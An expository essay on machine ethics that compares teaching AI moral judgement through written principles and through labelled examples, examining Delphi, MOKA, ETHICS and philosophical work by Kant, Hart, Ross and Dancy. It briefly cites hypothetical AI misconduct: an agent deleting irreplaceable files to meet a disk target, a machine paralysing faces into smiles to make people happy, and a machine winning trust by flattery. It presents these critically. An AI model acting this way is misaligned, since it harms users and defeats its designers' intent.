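# Teaching machines moral judgement by examples or by rules

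## What it means to teach morality by rules or by examples

Machine ethics is the study of how to build computer systems that take moral considerations into account. People in the field disagree about whether to teach these systems by rules or by examples. Some write down general principles, such as "do not lie", and program the machine to apply them. Others collect descriptions of particular situations, record people's judgements of each one, and train the machine to predict those judgements.

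*Can machines learn morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known argument for learning from situations, which is that humans can understand and follow abstract directives, while AI, "at least in its current form, cannot". For this reason, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington did not simply give principles to Delphi, the AI system they presented in October 2021. Delphi judges short descriptions of actions. It answers "it's good" to "helping a friend" and "it's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news".

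Two years later, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) repeated the claim in *MOKA*, which describes a system that finds morally loaded events in news articles and works out who did what to whom. They wrote that people can understand abstract moral principles directly, without concrete cases, but that the same principles "are too perplexing for machines", and they cited the Delphi paper in support. The Delphi team has since retreated a little. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the 2025 journal version, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues wrote only that it is challenging for AI to apply abstract rules in complex real situations. This is a weaker claim than saying that machines cannot apply them, and it supports quite different conclusions.

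### Principles, rules, scenarios and labels

A *principle* is a general moral statement meant to cover many situations, such as "do not lie" or the Golden Rule. A *rule* is a principle specific enough to settle what to do whenever its stated conditions hold. For example, "stop at a red light" is a rule, but "drive with care for others" is too general to be one. Even the red-light rule needs more conditions than it first appears to. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), describes a design for automated vehicles in which an ambulance carrying a patient in mortal danger may run the light. Most authors use the words "principle" and "rule" loosely. The survey itself lists Kant's Categorical Imperative under "general rules", next to "domain-specific rules" such as traffic laws and military rules of engagement.

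A *scenario* is a short description of a concrete action and its circumstances, such as "killing a bear to save a child". A *label* is the judgement attached to a scenario, such as "it's okay" or "it's wrong", which the model learns to predict. In "lying to protect my loved one's feelings", an example the Delphi team uses, a principle against lying conflicts with one against hurting loved ones. Someone working from principles needs some way to weigh the two, whereas someone working from labelled scenarios is given the result of the weighing, usually without the reasons.

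In a *rule-based approach*, the designers state the principles or rules and the machine applies them. Zhong and colleagues describe one example, a household robot that Van Dang and colleagues built in 2017. It applies Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to keep humans from harm, obey them unless that causes harm, and protect itself unless that conflicts with either duty. When someone asks the robot to order food, it looks up the person's state of health and the food's effects in a stored table. It then scores each possible action from −5 to 5 on each law and performs the action with the highest total.

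Someone had to turn Asimov's laws into arithmetic, and a plain sum of that kind does not preserve their order of priority. An action that scores −5 for harm to a human and +5 on each of the other two laws totals +5, so it beats a harmless action that scores +1 on all three and totals +3.

In an *example-based approach* the designers supply many scenarios with labels, and nobody writes the rule that connects them.

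### Training and testing a language model

Delphi and MOKA both start from a language model, a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to fit in a given place. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, from millions of them to more than a trillion. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, set out the usual order of training. The parameters start at random values. In *pretraining*, the model works through a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), and at each point predicts the next token from those before it. The training procedure then shifts the parameters so that the true next token becomes more probable. In symbols, it seeks the parameters Θ that make this sum as large as possible:

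L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, and k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use. Some models fill in blanked-out words instead, but the idea is the same. Nobody labels anything at this stage, so anything the model learns about lying or stealing comes from how people happen to write about them.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of that model on a smaller, chosen set of data. For moral judgement, the data are labelled scenarios. The procedure gives the model a scenario such as "helping a friend spread fake news", compares its answer with the label "it's bad", adjusts the model's parameters to bring the answer closer to the label, and moves on to the next scenario. Delphi's training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, holds 1.7 million judgements from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Whatever the model learns is stored in its parameters,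 not in written rules that anyone could read.

A user can also give a model examples without training it, by putting a few worked cases into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and adding the new case at the end. These *in-context examples* guide the model's answer without changing its parameters. The user can just as easily put a written principle in the prompt, which is one reason examples and rules are harder to tell apart for current models than they were for the household robot.

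To see whether training has worked, researchers hold back some of the labelled data and compare the model's answers with it. *Accuracy* is the share of answers that match. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi matches the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of held-out Norm Bank examples. An answer counts as correct if it agrees with the label, so someone who thinks the crowdworkers were wrong about some cases will consider some of Delphi's correct answers mistakes.

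Held-out scenarios also come from the same collection as the training scenarios and may closely resemble them. *Generalisation* here means giving correct answers on cases unlike those seen in training, and testing it requires cases built for the purpose. The Delphi team wrote 259 such situations, adding context of varying complexity to basic actions. Newer models may also have been trained on test items, a problem van Duijn and colleagues call data contamination. Pretraining data now often covers a considerable share of the internet, and companies frequently do not disclose their sources. The Norm Bank has been public for years, so a recent model's high score on it could reflect moral competence, memorisation, or both.

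### Three distinctions that often travel together

Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi's framework as "bottom-up, descriptive, and example-based", unlike an older tradition that is "top-down, prescriptive, and rule-based". Zhang and colleagues also pair "prescriptive" with "rule-based", and choose the opposite of both. Many real systems fit this grouping, but it conflates the form of the teaching material (rules or examples), the direction in which the designers work (top-down or bottom-up), and the status of the answers (prescriptive or descriptive).

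A *top-down* approach works from general principles towards particular judgements, and a *bottom-up* approach works from particular judgements towards general patterns. The terms go back to papers by Colin Allen and coauthors from 2000 onwards, and Allen, Smit and Wallach used both, along with "hybrid", in the subtitle of *Artificial morality* (2005). Wallach (2007) explained them in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*. In a top-down design, a comprehensive ethical theory such as utilitarianism "defines the control architecture" of the system. In a bottom-up design, the agent tries out courses of action and earns rewards for praiseworthy ones, and any goal "functions more as an ideal to be discovered". Wallach's examples were evolutionary algorithms, simulations of artificial life, and machines that go through something like a child's moral development.

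The Delphi team uses "bottom-up" more narrowly, to mean extracting patterns from a large stock of people's verdicts. They model this on a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to present many people with many cases and look for what their judgements have in common. Rawls expected a careful theorist to then write the patterns down as general principles, whereas Delphi's procedure leaves them in the model's parameters. So working bottom-up can still produce principles.

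A statement is *descriptive* if it reports what people judge to be right and *prescriptive* if it states what is right. Jiang and colleagues insist that their aim is strictly descriptive, and that drawing prescriptive conclusions would take further arguments. But a user who types in a question and reads "it's wrong" sees no such caveat in the answer. Olson, in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, objects that purely descriptive systems can only give ethical outputs if they "get lucky with ethical inputs". That objection would be misplaced against an opinion survey, but it applies as soon as anyone uses the system for guidance.

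The Social Chemistry dataset consists largely of *rules of thumb*, which are one-sentence everyday norms. According to *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023), crowdworkers read about situations and wrote these norms to go with them. A rule of thumb has the form of a rule because it is a general statement. But it is a descriptive rule, since nobody derived it from a theory and the researchers who collected it treat it as a record of what people think.

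By contrast, four of the five parts of ETHICS, a dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues, start from theories or concepts in moral philosophy: justice, utilitarianism, duty and virtue. Crowdworkers then wrote scenarios to fit them. A model trained on the duty scenarios is given only examples, but those examples were based on a principle. Takeshita and colleagues fine-tuned models on the utilitarian, duty and virtue parts and classed their work as top-down, although the training method was much the same as Delphi's. They concede that the link to theory is loose. The crowdworkers were not specialists, and for the utilitarian part they rated only the well-being of the person in the sentence, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone affected.

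Experts' verdicts on cases are also hard to classify. The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers analysed and published 400 scenarios from engineering work, with extracts from the professional code and a recommendation for each. These are examples, but each recommendation is advice on what engineers ought to do. Zhong and colleagues still class them as descriptive ethics, because their scheme puts datasets of examples in that category. They also list ETHICS twice, under virtue and under surveys of the public, and acknowledge that such sorting is partly subjective.

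| Teaching material | Form | Direction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' verdicts in the Norm Bank | Examples | Bottom-up | Descriptive |
| Asimov's laws in the household robot | Rules | Top-down | Prescriptive |
| A rule of thumb in Social Chemistry | Rule | Bottom-up | Descriptive |
| A scenario in ETHICS that illustrates a theory of duty | Example | Top-down | Prescriptive in origin |
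| The engineering board's recommendation on a case | Example | Mixed, since the board draws on a code | Prescriptive |

The claim that principles are too perplexing for machines, if true, favours teaching morality by examples over teaching it by rules. Taking those examples from crowdworkers rather than ethicists, or starting from popular opinion rather than a theory, needs a separate argument.

### Why the choice matters

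Moral judgement matters wherever a system advises people or acts for them. Takeshita and colleagues mention automated driving, decision support in healthcare, and everyday advice. Wallach described how a program's recommendation might in effect become the decision in a hospital. An audit trail records the recommendation, and a doctor who overrides it would have to explain why if the case went to court, so the doctor goes along with it. Some language models can act without a person carrying out their advice. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues covers these *agentic* models, which take actions and adjust to the results, and has sections on assistants for shopping, medicine and trading.

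When a rule-based system makes a bad decision, someone can in principle find the rule responsible and argue about it or change it. Zhong and colleagues credit systems built on formal logic with this kind of traceability, but note that people must encode all the relevant information by hand and that the systems may falter outside the well-defined settings they were built for. A model that has learned from examples will give a verdict on nearly anything a user types in, including situations its designers never thought of, but nobody can point to the rule that produced the verdict. A person asking a chatbot about a white lie can ignore the answer, but if the system is placing trades or sending emails on its own, its verdict may take effect before anyone reads it.

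## The argument that principles are too hard for machines to apply

People who teach a machine by examples can't point to the rule behind its verdicts. The Delphi and MOKA teams accept this limitation partly because they think a machine could make little use of a principle if given one. They have stated this view much more firmly in some papers than in others.

### Four versions of one claim

The Delphi team released its first preprint, *Delphi*, in October 2021. According to its abstract, broad ethical rules such as "thou shalt not kill" may seem easy to state, but applying them to real situations "is far more complex". This difficulty comes from the task itself, so judges and parents face it as much as machines do. In July 2022, Jiang and colleagues rewrote the preprint under its present title, *Can machines learn morality?*, and now stated flatly that AI "cannot" follow abstract directives.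 Zhang and colleagues strengthened the claim in 2023, and Jiang and colleagues softened it in the 2025 journal version.

| Version | What people can do | What machines can do |
|---|---|---|
| First preprint, October 2021 | No comparison | Applying rules to real situations "is far more complex" than stating them |
| Revised preprint, July 2022 | "understand and follow abstract high-level directives" | "at least in its current form, cannot" |
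| MOKA, 2023 | Understand principles directly, with no need of concrete scenarios | Principles are "too perplexing for machines" |
| Journal version, 2025 | "understand and reflect on" directives and apply them as needed | "challenging for AI to apply abstract rules" in complex situations |

The 2022 version limited the claim to the present with the phrase "in its current form", and it mainly concerned GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. MOKA dropped that limit. Zhang and colleagues call principles too perplexing there, but a page earlier they write that moral reasoning critically requires prior knowledge of moral principles, such as "a person of practical wisdom" would have. So they think a machine needs principles and should learn them from scenarios.

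In the 2025 wording, the hard situations are now those in which principles conflict "without conclusive ways to resolve them". If that is right, people cannot conclusively resolve these conflicts either.

Stating principles is pointless if machines cannot apply them at all. If machines can apply them, but with difficulty, they need help, and worked examples are one of several ways to provide it.

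### The argument and its example

None of these authors sets the argument out in steps. A fair reconstruction goes like this:

1. To apply a principle to a case, one must recognise that the principle bears on the case, interpret its terms, and weigh it against any rival principles.
2. Machines do these things badly.
3. A labelled scenario gives the machine the result of all this work, because the person who labelled it has already done it.
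4. So machines learn moral judgement better from labelled scenarios than from principles.

The Delphi team's example of a white lie, "lying to protect my loved one's feelings", shows what the three steps involve. Suppose a woman gives a concert that goes badly, and her brother tells her it was wonderful.

Recognizing which principles apply to a case can be difficult. The words "it was wonderful" don't reveal that they are a lie, so an observer has to know what the brother really thought to see that the principle against lying applies. To see that the principle about hurting loved ones also applies, the observer has to predict how she would react to the truth. Other principles may apply too, such as respecting her wish for an honest opinion, and a principle doesn't specify which others might conflict with it.

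Whoever applies the principles must first interpret them, deciding whether "lie" covers a polite remark that both of them recognise as politeness, and whether "hurt" covers one evening's disappointment or only something worse. These decisions can settle the case before the principles are weighed against each other. If polite exaggeration is not lying, the principle against lying does not apply and the brother has nothing to justify.

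If both principles do apply, they have to be weighed against each other, and a fixed ranking soon gives wrong answers. Always putting kindness first would let him hide a medical diagnosis from her to spare her feelings, while always putting honesty first would make him give his frank opinion in the interval, minutes before she went back on stage.

A crowdworker who reads the Delphi team's phrase works through all of this in a few seconds and writes, say, "it's okay". The model receives the phrase and the label, but not the reasoning that connects them. One crowdworker might think that white lies are not really lies, another that they are lies but kindness outweighs the wrong, and another that the sister would want her brother to spare her. All of them write "it's okay", but they might well disagree about the diagnosis.

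### Rules do not apply themselves

The premise that a principle is not enough by itself has a long history. In *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant argued that logic could teach people which cases fall under a rule only by giving them a further rule for applying the first. Applying the further rule also takes judgement, so adding rules never removes the need for it. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can exercise but no school can teach, and that a student who has learned other people's rules may still not know when to use them.

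Ludwig Wittgenstein took the point further in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined a pupil who is told to continue a series of even numbers by adding two. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and believes that this is going on in the same way. The pupil can understand "add two" like this, and could take any further explanation in some unexpected way too. Wittgenstein still thought that people can follow rules. He thought that at some point they grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this grasp in what they go on to do, against a background of shared training and custom.

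In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a more moderate claim about law. He argued that the general words in rules have a core of settled cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, where somebody has to make a choice. He called this feature of rules *open texture*. For example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Better drafting cannot remove the fringe altogether, because lawmakers do not foresee every case and have not decided what they would want in the cases they failed to foresee. Whether "lie" covers a kind word after a bad concert is the same sort of question.

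Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, applied these ideas to AI. They argue that any rule or goal can be read in an unspecifiable number of ways, so an inventive machine may find a reading that fits the words but that its designers would reject. In "promote the greatest happiness for the greatest number", for example, happiness might mean material comfort, physical pleasure or psychological well-being, and the rule does not specify which. Defining the word does not solve the problem, because the definition is also open to interpretation. They borrow an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a machine ordered to make people happy concludes that the best way is to make them smile, and paralyses their faces into a grin.

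Badea and Artus's best illustration is the "flying wedge", which, by their account, American football teams discovered in the first half of the twentieth century. The whole team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged. No rule forbade it and it worked very well. Officials banned it because it was dangerous and made the game a dull contest of strength, although the rules did not mention skill or flair. Badea and Artus argue that people often do not know what they value until somebody threatens it, which would explain why they cannot write it all down beforehand. They add that a machine that interprets its goal in a strange way is more dangerous the more power it has to affect the world, so a chess program that does this harms nobody.

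These points support premise 1, but they also create a problem for the rest of the argument, because Kant, Wittgenstein and Hart were writing about people. If the gap between a rule and its application made rules impossible to use, people could not use them either, but they do so every day. Something closes the gap for people, whether talent, training or custom, and it is an open question whether machines can acquire enough of it.

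Badea and Artus also move rather fast from the number of possible readings to the risk of a bad one. "Add two" has endless readings, and almost every schoolchild picks the same one. How often a machine will pick a strange one depends on the machine. (Philosophers who doubt that there are any true general principles have a different objection, and premise 1 does not depend on it.)

### The analogy with hand-coded AI

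The first Delphi preprint dismissed attempts to apply guidelines from ethical theory to real situations as "arbitrary and simplistic". In a reply, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat and colleagues wrote that the Delphi team was "asserting without evidence" that this is so. Later versions of the preprint cite two papers at this point, both older than modern language models.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, wanted a software agent to obey Asimov's law against harming humans. (Oren Etzioni later became a coauthor of the Delphi papers.) In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent complies by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup. Their agent was a *planner*, a program that builds sequences of actions by manipulating logical formulas. The word "harm" means nothing to such a program, so they gave it narrower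 commands instead. The command *dont-disturb* takes a logical sentence C, for example "this item is on the backup tape or still exists as a file". A plan obeys the command if, for every item θ and every step j of the plan,

if C is true of θ in the initial state W₀, then C is true of θ in the state Wⱼ.

Before the planner adds "delete paper.tex" to its plan, it checks the effect of deletion against C. Deletion would make C false unless a copy is on tape, so the planner either copies the file to tape first or does not delete it.

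This planner follows rules very well when it has complete information and nothing else changes the world. Weld and Etzioni had to make the hard decisions themselves. They decided which conditions count as harm. They also decided that the agent need only avoid adding new violations, so a private file that everyone can already read may stay that way. They settled conflicts in advance with a fixed order, in which *dont-disturb* overrides the user's orders, and those orders override *restore*, a command to tidy up afterwards. Their paper shows how hard it is to define "harm" in logic, but it has no bearing on how well a machine would apply the English word.

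The other paper the Delphi team cites, Anderson (2008), argues that Asimov's Three Laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics. It objects only to those particular laws, and Susan Leigh Anderson was not generally sceptical about machines using principles. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons recall a 2006 project in which they used machine learning to extract a decision principle from medical dilemmas on which ethicists had clear intuitions.

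Jiang and colleagues also compare teaching ethics by rules with "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", the older programme of writing out the rules of intelligence in logical form. Such systems proved "astonishingly brittle" in the varied conditions of the real world, because they could handle only inputs their programmers had foreseen. Modern systems learn from many examples and cope much better. Their thought is that learning from examples will work better for ethics too.

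The history is right, but the analogy confuses two ways a machine can use a rule. In hand-coded AI the rules *are* the program, so when they fail to cover a case the machine has no other guidance. When someone writes "do not deceive the user" in a language model's prompt, the model reads the rule as text. Nobody has to translate "deceive" into logic, because the model already has a working grasp of the word from the enormous number of sentences in its pretraining data. Learning from examples may therefore be what allows a machine to use principles, since examples taught it the language in which people state them.

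Older surveys of the field give mixed support to the premise that principles are too hard for machines to apply. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) lists choosing the rules and resolving conflicts between them as obstacles for rule-based systems, but also judges rules easier to implement than general virtues. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) classes the choice between competing rules as a philosophical challenge because there is no consensus on how to make it, so a better machine would not remove the difficulty.

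*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) comes closest to the Delphi claim in saying that general rules may seem trivial for humans but are harder to handle by computation. However, it is referring to the ability to decide, for any possible input, whether an action is appropriate under a set of rules. Humans cannot do that reliably either, and a useful adviser does not need to.

Delphi's results do not test premise 2, because Jiang and colleagues report no run that gave a model a written principle to apply. In the journal version, GPT-3 matched the crowdworkers' labels on 60.2% of test items without examples in its prompt and on 82.8% with them, while Delphi matched 92.8%. This shows that examples help a model predict labels of the same kind. Premise 2 is well founded for logical planners, but for language models it was a conjecture in 2022. Only experiments can settle whether it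 holds for current models, which can discuss a principle at length.

### Examples need interpreting too

Premise 3, that a labelled scenario gives the machine the finished result, is true only for that scenario. People train models to judge new cases, and to do that a model must work out which features of the labelled cases mattered.

Wittgenstein's pupil had examples as well as an instruction, since every number he had written up to 1,000 was a correct example of adding two. Those examples fitted the teacher's rule and the pupil's rule equally well. Hart compared teaching by example with teaching by rule. A father who wants his son to behave properly in church can tell him that men and boys must take off their hats, or he can take off his own and tell the boy to do the same. A boy who gets only the demonstration may wonder whether he must use the same hand, do it slowly, or put the hat under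 the seat. Hart thought that both methods eventually leave doubtful cases.

A little arithmetic shows how much room the examples leave. Describe every lie by five yes-or-no features: whether the speaker gains by it, whether the truth would hurt, whether the listener asked for honesty, whether the listener needs the truth to make a decision, and whether the listener is likely to find out. This gives 2⁵ = 32 kinds of lie. Suppose that a dataset labels 20 of them "okay" or "wrong". A complete rule must also give a verdict on the other 12, and there are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to do that, all of which agree with every label. In general, with n features and m labelled kinds, the number of rules that fit is

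2^(2ⁿ − m).

Real situations have far more than five features, so even 1.7 million labels are consistent with an astronomical number of rules. Pretraining and the training procedure make a model more likely to learn some of these rules than others. The examples still have to be interpreted, but this happens inside the model, and it takes careful experiments to find out which rule it has learned.

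Badea and Artus's argument similarly applies to examples as well as rules. They hold that meaning is open to misinterpretation in any medium that represents it, whether natural language or code, and a labelled scenario is a piece of natural language. Under the slogan "Show, not Tell", they want designers to build values such as honesty explicitly into the machine's reasoning, give it goals such as earning its trainers' trust, and correct it as they see how it behaves. They do not propose a dataset of verdicts. The vagueness of a word like "honesty" then becomes an advantage, because the machine can be honest in ways that nobody listed. This may be a sensible plan, but the goal of being trusted is also open to misinterpretation, since a machine can win trust by flattery.

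Labelled scenarios also leave out part of the work of judging a situation. Whoever wrote "lying to protect my loved one's feelings" had already classified the remark as a lie and identified the motive. A model that learns from such phrases gets little practice at spotting a lie in "it was wonderful". Moral judgements also often depend on knowledge of the world, which Delphi had to get from elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues therefore built it on UNICORN, a model already trained on common-sense questions. Judging whether one may ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, for instance, requires knowing what a live socket does. A machine applying "do not endanger children" could draw on the same knowledge.

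Delphi learned from general statements as well as scenarios. About 478,000 of the Norm Bank's 1.7 million items, more than a quarter, are statements of norms that the model must accept or reject. The team took rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", to which the right answer is "yes, it is kind", and generated reversed versions such as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", to which the right answer is "no, it is kind". This training included something very like one of the two principles in the white-lie case, so Delphi's accuracy is poor evidence that scenarios work without general statements.

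Examples still have one advantage. When a doubtful case turns up, someone can label it and so settle it without finding a formula that also gets the diagnosis and the concert right. People can often do this even when they cannot state the principle they are using. The objection shows only that examples also need interpretation. To reach its conclusion, the argument needs a further premise, that machines extend verdicts to new cases better than they apply principles to them, and premises 1 to 3 do not establish this.

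### How people learn principles

The argument also includes a claim about people. Jiang and colleagues wrote only that people can understand and follow abstract directives. Zhang and colleagues added that people need no concrete scenarios to do so. But an adult may well be able to follow a directive because of twenty years of stories, quarrels and corrections.

Kant thought that cases were indispensable. Just after the passage on judgement, he remarks that a doctor, a judge or a statesman may have many fine rules in mind and still stumble in applying them, sometimes because they lack practice with examples and real business. He thought the great benefit of examples was that they sharpen judgement, although they can also blur a person's grasp of a rule because they seldom match it exactly. According to Badea and Artus, Aristotle held that practical wisdom comes only with long experience. MOKA's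 own model of someone who knows the principles is a person of practical wisdom, so that model is hard to use in support of the view that people can do without cases.

There is experimental evidence too, though not about morality. In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read a story about a problem and its solution, then try a problem on a different subject that called for the same idea. Adding a written statement of the underlying principle made little difference when people read only one story, but it was a great help when they read two such stories. People who read two stories often worked out the principle themselves while describing what the stories had in common. So the adults in these experiments could use a stated principle, but they needed more than one story to benefit much from it.

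The Delphi team does not always insist on the contrast either. In GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, Yejin Choi, one of Delphi's senior authors, recommends teaching AI "in the way that we teach humans, particularly human children". Her recommendation is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that human and machine intelligence differ so fundamentally that machines must learn from cases even though people can learn from principles. If children learn from cases first and can use principles later, a machine might do the same.

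### The researchers' own values

Jiang and colleagues give a second reason for working from examples. In the 2022 preprint, they observe that society has reached no consensus on the general principles of morality. Scientists who chose some principles and built them into a machine would be imposing their own values, which is "not an appropriate social role for scientists alone". Jiang and colleagues say this would hold even if the top-down approach were technically feasible. In the 2025 version, they argue more modestly that researchers need a good deal of discretion merely to decide which principles to consider, and that starting from many people's views of many scenarios reduces this need. They concede that complete neutrality may be impossible and that they made some value-laden choices themselves.

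This reason is better than the first in one respect, because progress in AI will not make it obsolete. But it supports letting the public supply the moral content, and the public could supply principles. Researchers could ask thousands of people which general statements they accept and how they would rank them. Researchers could also write and label every scenario themselves, and the examples would then reflect only their own values.

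Neutrality is a reason to use examples only if people agree more about cases than about principles. Sometimes they do, since people with different theories of why lying is wrong can still agree that the brother did nothing terrible. On harder cases they disagree about the verdict as well, and someone on the research team then has to decide whose labels to use and how to combine them. One can test how much of the researchers' own outlook gets back in through these choices. The 2025 paper describes collecting views on "many simple and familiar scenarios", which are the ones people are most likely to agree on and least need a machine's advice about.

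## Whether moral knowledge can be stated as principles

Anyone who asks the public for its principles, or programs a machine with them, assumes that principles can capture what people know about right and wrong. Some philosophers deny this. They think even a machine that correctly interpreted every principle it was given would lack moral judgement, because nobody could give it a complete set.

*Moral particularism* is the view that moral judgement does not depend on true general principles, and *generalism* is the view that it does. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, allows in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that there may be some true principles, but he thinks a good judge could manage without them and that relying on them can lead to mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives as one motive for the view that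 brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles throughout history, and none of their proposals has won wide agreement. This is weak evidence on its own, because people also disagree about particular cases.

### Ross's duties

Philosophers use "moral principle" in two ways. If "breaking promises is wrong" is an *absolute* principle, every act of promise-breaking is wrong, whatever its merits. If it is a *contributory* principle, promise-breaking always counts against an act, but other features of the act may outweigh it.

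Two absolute principles cannot both be true if they conflict. If one is that every act of type A is wrong, another is that every act of type B is right, and some act is both types, then one of the principles is false. But a brother who praises his sister's bad concert does seem to have a real reason to be honest and a real reason to be kind, and contributory principles allow for both reasons.

W. D. Ross worked out the classic theory of this kind in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed seven *prima facie duties*: to keep promises, make up for wrongs, return kindnesses, be just, help others, improve oneself, and avoid harming anyone. Each duty always counts, but another can outweigh it. Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident on the way. Ross thought he should prevent the accident, even if this meant breaking the promise.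 The promise still counts, which is why he owes his friend an explanation.

Ross gave no fixed ranking of his seven duties. He thought that avoiding harm usually matters more than doing good, but he could find no general rule for weighing one duty against another in a particular case. A machine programmed with only the list of duties would therefore have no way to determine how much weight to give each one.

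A little notation shows what is in dispute. Let xᵢ be 1 if feature i is present in a case and 0 if it is absent, and let wᵢ be its weight, positive if the feature favours the act and negative if it counts against it. The act is right if this total is above zero:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The simplest theory fixes every weight once and for all. For Ross, the sign of each weight is fixed but its size varies from case to case, and people have to judge the size. Dancy denies that even the sign is fixed. (He also doubts that moral reasons simply add up.)

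### Features that change sides

Dancy's central premise is the *holism of reasons*, the claim that a feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it.

Suppose a dinner guest thinks of a very funny remark about the host's burnt pie. If the host is already laughing about the pie, the remark's humour is a reason to make it. But if the host has just left the table in tears, the humour is a reason to keep quiet, because everyone will laugh and the laughter will hurt. In that case, a funnier remark would be worse than a dull one. If the humour still counted in favour of the remark and was merely outweighed by the hurt, the funnier remark would be a little less bad.

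Dancy thinks reasons of every kind can change with context. When something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy sees no grounds for expecting moral reasons to be more regular. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is considerate, he remarks, but that is no reason to do it if the person is a torturer at work.

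Generalists usually reply that such examples leave out part of the reason. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), Dancy considers someone who borrows a book and then discovers that the lender stole it from a library. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but Dancy says it is no reason at all in this case. A generalist can answer that the full reason was always "I borrowed it from someone entitled to lend it", which always counts in favour of returning the book. Generalists respond to further exceptions by adding more clauses of this kind.

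Dancy objects that these clauses play a different role from reasons. The fact that a promise was not made under threat does not favour keeping it, but is an *enabling condition*, something that has to hold before the promise can count. The longer statement therefore guarantees that it contains a reason, and Dancy sees no need for this guarantee. He may be right about what a reason is, but a programmer would welcome the guarantee. For programming, it matters much more whether the list of clauses ever ends.

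### Learning from finitely many cases

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) is the most influential reply to particularism. It begins with someone who hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. The person then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and judges the act right. After learning that many more people died as a result, the person judges it wrong again. Each time, the person changes the verdict because of facts about the case, described without moral words.

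One argument that moral knowledge can be stated as principles runs roughly as follows. Two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way, a claim philosophers call *supervenience* and most particularists accept. So in theory one could list the full non-moral description of every possible right act. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of cases, then apply it to new ones, and other people understand them. If the acts on the list had nothing in common, a learner would have nothing to pick up, and no amount of training would help with the next case. So the acts must share a pattern, and a moral principle describes that pattern.

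Neither side counts the endless list as a principle, because it explains nothing and is full of irrelevant detail. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument depends on inferring a pattern from successful learning. Wittgenstein's pupil, who continued "add two" in an unexpected way, shows that examples alone do not determine what a learner will pick up, but the argument requires only that most learners pick up the same thing.

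Dancy replied in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He accepted for the sake of argument that people acquire moral concepts from instances, but denied that one must be a generalist to recognise the similarities between those instances. He compared moral learning to learning the word "and". A competent speaker understands "two and two make four", "the smoke rose higher and higher", and "And what do you think you are doing?", said to a child who should be in bed. Dancy thinks these uses share no core meaning. The speaker has learned a range of things "and" can do, and can recognise a new one.

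In the same way, a tactless teenager who sees why tact mattered on one occasion learns to look out for it on others. The teenager should conclude only that it might matter again, not that it must. Dancy also suggested that artificial neural networks might show how a system could extend its verdicts to new cases without using moral principles.

In *Rules*, Paul Churchland points out that social animals learn how to behave in a group even though they have no language in which to state a rule. Chess masters and pianists cannot write down rules that would turn a reader into another master. Such skill could be stored in the connections of a brain or a neural network. But the inability to state a rule does not show that there isn't one. Grammar has many rules, for example, and most English speakers hear at once that "she have went" is wrong but cannot explain why.

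Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a principle. If any pattern that a learner can pick up is a principle, Jackson, Pettit and Smith have a strong case, but some of their principles may be useless to anyone writing instructions. Marcello Guarini uses a narrower test in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, asking whether a standard is *surveyable*, meaning short and simple enough for a person to reason with. Morality could have a pattern and still fail that test. Tsu goes further in *Shapelessness and predication*, arguing that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have not shown that any non-moral pattern exists, so particularism remains tenable.

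### Principles that allow for exceptions

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defended generalism in *Principled Ethics* (2006) without denying that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. They argue that holism is compatible with principles, because a principle can specify when a feature counts and in which direction. For example, the principle that pleasure is good unless it is pleasure in someone else's suffering covers in one short sentence both the cases where pleasure counts and those where it doesn't, and a holist would expect there to be both. They find the same structure in Kant. On their reading, making someone happy counts in favour of an act only if the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law.

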